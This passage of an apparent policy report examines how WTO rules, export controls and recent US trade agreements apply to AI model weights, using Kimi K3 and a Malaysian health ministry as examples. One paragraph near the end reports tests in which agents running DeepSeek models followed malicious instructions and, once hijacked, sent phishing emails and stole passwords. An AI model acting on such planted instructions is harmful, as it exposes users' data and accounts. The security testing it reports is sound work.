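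But a ban aimed at hacking would have to be consistent. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its laws were necessary to protect public morals, but still lost because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Canada would have a similar problem if it banned K3 for its hacking ability but allowed an equally capable American open-weight model.

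### Essential security

Canada would probably rely on the security exception instead. It allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. The relevant ones here are services for the military and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. Panels have disagreed in four sets of rulings:

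- In 2019 a panel upheld Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It decided for itself that there had been an emergency since 2014, and then required only that the restrictions be plausible as protection against it.
- In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between that and Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.
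- In December 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because worldwide overproduction was not an emergency of this kind.
- The same month another panel rejected the American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label, because relations were not bad enough.

The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020, so the rulings never took effect. All four concerned goods or intellectual property, but the GATS exception has nearly the same wording.

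On this reasoning, competition over AI and accusations of distillation wouldn't justify Canada's ban. Proof that the Chinese government was using such models to attack Canadian infrastructure might justify it. The panel would then require little more than a plausible link between the attacks and the ban. A ban limited to companies that supply the Canadian armed forces would have a better chance, because the exception covers military supply separately.

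Governments had a similar argument over apps in October 2020, when China told the WTO's services council that American restrictions on TikTok and WeChat, and India's bans on Chinese apps, broke GATS. China called the American criteria subjective and more burdensome than necessary. The United States replied that it was protecting national security, though it didn't formally cite the exception, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *App Bans and International Trade Obligations* (2020). The discussion produced no ruling.

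The blog raises doubts about how much certainty digital trade agreements can offer if governments can invoke security so easily. The doubt is stronger for the CPTPP than for GATS, because the CPTPP's security exception isn't limited to listed situations. A member that banned a Japanese model would only have to claim that it considered the ban necessary for its security, and a panel might be able to review only whether it made that claim in good faith.

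Even winning a WTO case against a ban might achieve little. China and Canada both belong to a group of WTO members that use arbitration in place of the missing Appellate Body, so Canada couldn't block a ruling by appealing. The United States could, because it isn't in the group. If the loser keeps its ban, the winner may retaliate in proportion to the trade it has lost. Antigua received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. China could claim Moonshot's lost sales of hosted access, but not the lost downloads of its weights, because those are free.

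### Export licences

Article XI of the GATT, the WTO's goods treaty, forbids nearly all restrictions on imports and exports except duties and other charges, and it explicitly covers export licences. In 1988, before the WTO existed, a GATT panel held that Japan's licensing of semiconductor exports was an illegal restriction because officials had taken up to three months to issue some licences.

China's draft has two kinds of licence. Officials could refuse the ordinary licence and could take nine weeks to decide, so requiring one for a box of drives would clearly be a restriction. Requiring an automatic licence that arrives in a few days probably wouldn't be. The American control of 2025 would have had the same problem as the ordinary licence. It also favoured 18 foreign partners, which could break the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, because that rule covers export formalities. China's promise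 of easier treatment for members of its AI cooperation organisation could break the rule too.

All of this applies to weights shipped on physical drives. When a lab sends the same file over a private link, GATT Article XI applies only if the download counts as a good, and no tribunal has decided that it does.

Either government would also invoke security. The GATT's security exception covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, which fits a refusal to supply a weapons laboratory better than a licence requirement that applies to every buyer in the world. Countries have controlled exports of dual-use goods for decades and have rarely challenged one another's controls. But China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. No panel has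 ruled on an export control for software or weights.

If weights are a service, WTO law places almost no limits on export controls over them. GATS protects foreign services and suppliers, but it has no equivalent of GATT article XI, which limits restrictions on a country's own exports. If Beijing refused to license the export of a Chinese model to a German bank, Germany would have no GATS claim. Governments that want to control their own labs' weights therefore have a reason to prefer the services classification, even though it would give those labs fewer rights against a foreign ban.

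## American trade deals and the promotion of American models abroad

A government worried about foreign AI models can restrict them at home or promote its own models to other countries. The Trump administration has put most of its effort abroad into promoting American models. It encourages American developers to publish weights and helps American companies sell complete AI systems to foreign buyers. It has also signed trade agreements that could discourage some purchases from China.

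### Open weights as an export

The White House set out its policy on open models in America's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025. The plan supports open models partly for practical reasons: start-ups can build on them without depending on the developer of a closed model, and governments can run them on sensitive data that they couldn't send to an outside provider. It also claims that open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become the global standard in parts of business and research. The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly, but asks the government to create a supportive environment for open models, partly by making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

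Two weeks later, OpenAI released two open-weight models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as responding that policymakers had been debating a ban on open weights a year earlier. He wanted the United States to have the leading open models, both for other developers to build on and "for America to export".

Kratsios exaggerated the change, since the Biden administration had exempted published weights from its control on model weights, and its 2024 report had recommended monitoring them. But the Biden administration tolerated open models as long as the risks seemed manageable, whereas the Trump administration wanted foreigners to adopt them.

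### What an American package may contain

On the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up a programme to export American AI. One of its aims, according to the Federal Register (2025), is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet on embedding American technology deep in other countries' digital infrastructure.

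The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026. Each group had to offer five things together: AI hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education. American officials then promote the chosen packages to foreign buyers. The companies may also get referrals to government lenders and priority review of their export licences, though the Commerce Department guarantees neither financing nor a licence.

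These packages can include open-weight models, which face looser ownership rules than closed ones. Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to a closed model. An open model qualifies if an American-owned company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. For example, an American company could build a package for Kenya around an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A closed Mistral model would need an exception, which is available only for packages sold in the developer's home country.

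Commerce won't accept open-weight models from Chinese developers, even if an American company runs them on American chips. The call for proposals doesn't mention derivatives, so it is unclear whether Commerce would still treat Alibaba as the developer if an American company fine-tuned its Qwen model and released the result under the American company's own name. The Senate's proposed restriction on the Defense Department's use of Chinese models explicitly covers such derivatives.

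The programme permits the open exports that Kratsios wanted but does little to encourage them. Openness isn't a listed selection criterion, so a group gets no obvious credit for offering weights that the buyer can keep. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer closed models, since a buyer who has the weights can take them to another supplier.

### What the trade agreements require

In April 2025, Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly all trading partners, then offered lower rates to countries that made deals. Malaysia and Cambodia signed full agreements on 26 October 2025. Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026) lists six more signed by early March 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Taiwan. Ecuador signed on 13 March, according to Manak's *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*. Thai PBS World's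 *Commerce Minister hopes to conclude reciprocal trade deal with US soon* reports that Thailand was still negotiating in September.

The main texts of the first two agreements, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and its counterpart for Cambodia, don't mention AI, but several of their general clauses would still affect it.

| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
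|---|---|---|
| American digital services and products | No discrimination against them | No discrimination against them |
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Neither country may charge them | Cambodia may not charge them |
| Making American companies hand over technology or source code | Not allowed as a condition for doing business; exceptions include government procurement and specific investigations | Not allowed as a condition for doing business; the only exception is for specific investigations |
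| American export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align case by case, when the United States asks |
| American import restrictions on other countries | Match those relevant to US security, or agree on a timetable | Adopt similar measures that don't infringe Cambodia's sovereign interests |
| New digital trade agreements that jeopardise essential US interests | Consult the United States first | Consult the United States first |

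The clauses on technology are broader than the source-code clauses in older agreements because they also protect any "particular technology" and "other proprietary knowledge", which would cover a closed model's weights whether or not weights are source code. But the exception for investigations mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. A Malaysian regulator investigating a closed American model could demand its code but perhaps not its weights. The regulator's best answer would be that a single demand during an investigation isn't a condition for doing business.

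The ban on duties also helps Chinese models, because neither text limits it to American transmissions. Malaysia could not charge a duty on a copy of Kimi K3 downloaded from China, even though the WTO moratorium has lapsed.

Some later agreements are stricter about China. Taiwan has agreed to phase out technology from "countries of concern", according to Manak. If Guatemala, Taiwan or Bangladesh makes a digital trade agreement with certain countries, the United States may end its agreement with that partner and bring back the reciprocal tariff.

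### Agreements without their tariffs

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that presidents can't use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to set tariffs. That left the reciprocal tariffs without a legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *US Supreme Court holds IEEPA does not authorize tariffs* (2026). Trading partners had made concessions in return for lower rates of those tariffs. *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* (2026) notes that Taiwan's agreement, signed eight days before the ruling, refers to the executive order that imposed them.

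US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said two days after the ruling that the deals still stood, according to The Sun Daily's *US trade deals remain valid despite Supreme Court tariff ruling* (2026). Malaysia's agreement had not yet entered into force, which requires both countries to certify that they have completed their legal procedures. In July, Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani promised to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). The agreement was still unratified in late November, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*.

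Signing doesn't bring the other agreements into force either. The agreement with Cambodia takes effect only after both governments give notice that they have completed their internal procedures. Manak's tracker, updated through March 2026, records the signing of the agreements with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Indonesia but not their entry into force.

The agreements have since regained some importance because Washington is rebuilding its tariffs under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. It has charged a 10 percent tariff on Malaysian goods since 24 July over forced labour. On 25 November, Greer's office proposed tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* describes the two sets of tariffs together as a replacement for those the court struck down.

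The proposed tariff rate for Malaysia is up to 18 percent, including the 10 percent it already pays. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that the rate could rise to 25 percent if Washington is dissatisfied with the consultations or with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. The United States could therefore penalise Malaysia for failing to meet commitments it hasn't ratified. The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* reports that Johari is relying on the same agreement to argue that the total must not exceed 19 percent. The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027.

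### A Malaysian ministry chooses a Chinese model

Suppose Malaysia ratifies the agreement, and its health ministry wants an assistant that answers patients' questions in Malay. The ministry downloads Kimi K3, fine-tunes it, and runs it on government servers. The table shows what the agreement's main text would mean for this and some related decisions.

| What Malaysia does | Effect of the agreement |
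|---|---|
| Downloads K3, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own servers | Untouched |
| Pays Moonshot, which isn't on the Entity List, for technical help | Untouched |
| Pays Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, for technical help | Discouraged |
| Signs a digital trade agreement with China to support such projects | Consultation first, if the agreement jeopardises essential US interests |
| Excludes American models from the tender because they are American | Probably forbidden |
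| Makes every American hospital company in Malaysia use the K3 assistant | Forbidden |
| Keeps importing a Chinese AI service after Washington restricts it for security reasons and notifies Malaysia | Forbidden, unless the two countries agree on a timetable |

The agreement only obliges Malaysia to cooperate "with a view to restricting" dealings with listed companies such as Z.ai, and in a way that fits Malaysian law, so Malaysia would not automatically breach it by paying Z.ai. Downloading Z.ai's free weights from Hugging Face may not count as dealing with the company.

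The ministry's tender could probably require weights that it can run on its own machines. That would exclude closed American models, but not open ones from OpenAI or NVIDIA, so it wouldn't discriminate against American products as such. Naming K3 would be riskier. Malaysia could argue that it chose K3 for price and quality, and a footnote confirms its right to regulate in the public interest. The procurement exception wouldn't help, because it applies to the article on technology and source code, not the one on discrimination. Cambodia's agreement has no procurement exception.

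The duty to match American import restrictions could eventually matter most. It would currently require nothing, because American limits on Chinese models mostly concern what federal agencies buy. If the Commerce Department banned Chinese models from the American market, Malaysia would have to adopt a measure with equivalent effect or negotiate a timetable for doing so. Even then, the clause covers only a "good or service", and nobody has settled whether a free download is either.

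The duty to align with American export controls doesn't affect the download, since the United States doesn't control published weights and the ministry isn't exporting anything. The controls are more likely to affect the ministry's hardware, because since November most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have needed an American licence, whether or not the agreement is in force. If Moonshot ran the assistant from a rented data centre in Johor, the computing power it used could also count towards the American limit on serving Chinese companies.

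Guatemala would have less freedom because its agreement bars government purchases of certain goods and services from countries outside several trade arrangements. Manak thinks this restriction is probably aimed at China. A Guatemalan ministry might not be allowed to pay Moonshot for help, but downloading K3 for free probably wouldn't count as a purchase.

Malaysia could still face American tariffs over a decision that its agreement with the United States doesn't restrict. The agreement doesn't set up a tribunal, and it lets either country impose tariffs to protect its economic or national security. The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in November 2025 that the country kept full autonomy in its decisions. His claim is mostly right about choosing a model, but it understates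 the pressure on a country that exports a lot to the United States. Malaysia could leave the agreement with 180 days' notice, but it would still face the section 301 tariffs.

### Security, cost and independence

American officials argue that the United States and its partners both gain from using the same technology. When it announced the export programme, the International Trade Administration referred to global AI infrastructure built on American "technology, standards, and values". Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the administration sees the Malaysian agreement as a model for closing gaps in American controls by getting partners to help enforce them. Such help would clearly benefit the United States, but Malaysia gains only if it shares American security worries or gets something in return, such as faster chip licences.

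The best evidence for the security argument comes from NIST's September 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those using leading American models, according to *China's use of open-source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026). In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Running the model locally wouldn't fix this, because the problem is how the model behaves, not where the data goes. But the weakness matters much less for an assistant that can only answer questions than for one with access to patients' records and email. The results also predate K3, so the ministry would need to test the model it planned to use.

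Cost is part of the case for a Chinese model. The same article cites a comparison in which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and matched its capability scores. That comparison doesn't establish what the ministry would pay, because the ministry would run K3 on its own machines and need hardware and staff. CAISI's cost comparisons for DeepSeek V4 Pro were more mixed. The saving therefore probably depends on how heavily patients use the assistant.

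The argument from independence is stronger, as the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 showed. A ministry with its own copy of K3 could also adapt the model to Malay and to local law without asking the developer. Just Security expects many governments to adapt models in this way because they can't build advanced ones themselves. However, an American open-weight model offers the same protection, and with either model the ministry would still depend on Washington for more chips.

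### Does closed American AI leave the open market to China?

Just Security argues that restricting American open-weight releases wouldn't slow China and would send governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese models instead. The country whose models others build on would earn the commercial returns and influence technical standards. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave a similar warning in March 2026, saying Chinese labs had used permissive licences and low prices to spread their models around the world.

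There is good evidence that developers build on Chinese models. They have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Just Security. It is less clear whether this gives China lasting influence. A derivative may be a small experiment that nobody uses, and a ministry that runs a free copy of Moonshot's K3 sends the company no money or data.

The commission is more worried that Chinese factories will use AI to collect industrial data, which will improve the next models. Exporting American open models to Malaysia wouldn't prevent that.

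The argument is a convincing reason not to ban American open-weight releases, but the administration isn't proposing a ban. American companies have also continued to publish models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 in March 2026 and Reflection AI's Beam in October. The commission feared that Meta would stop publishing its most advanced models, but Meta now plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. However, the export programme does nothing to ensure that any of these models will handle Malay as well as K3 does at a similar cost, which is what matters for the Malaysian ministry.
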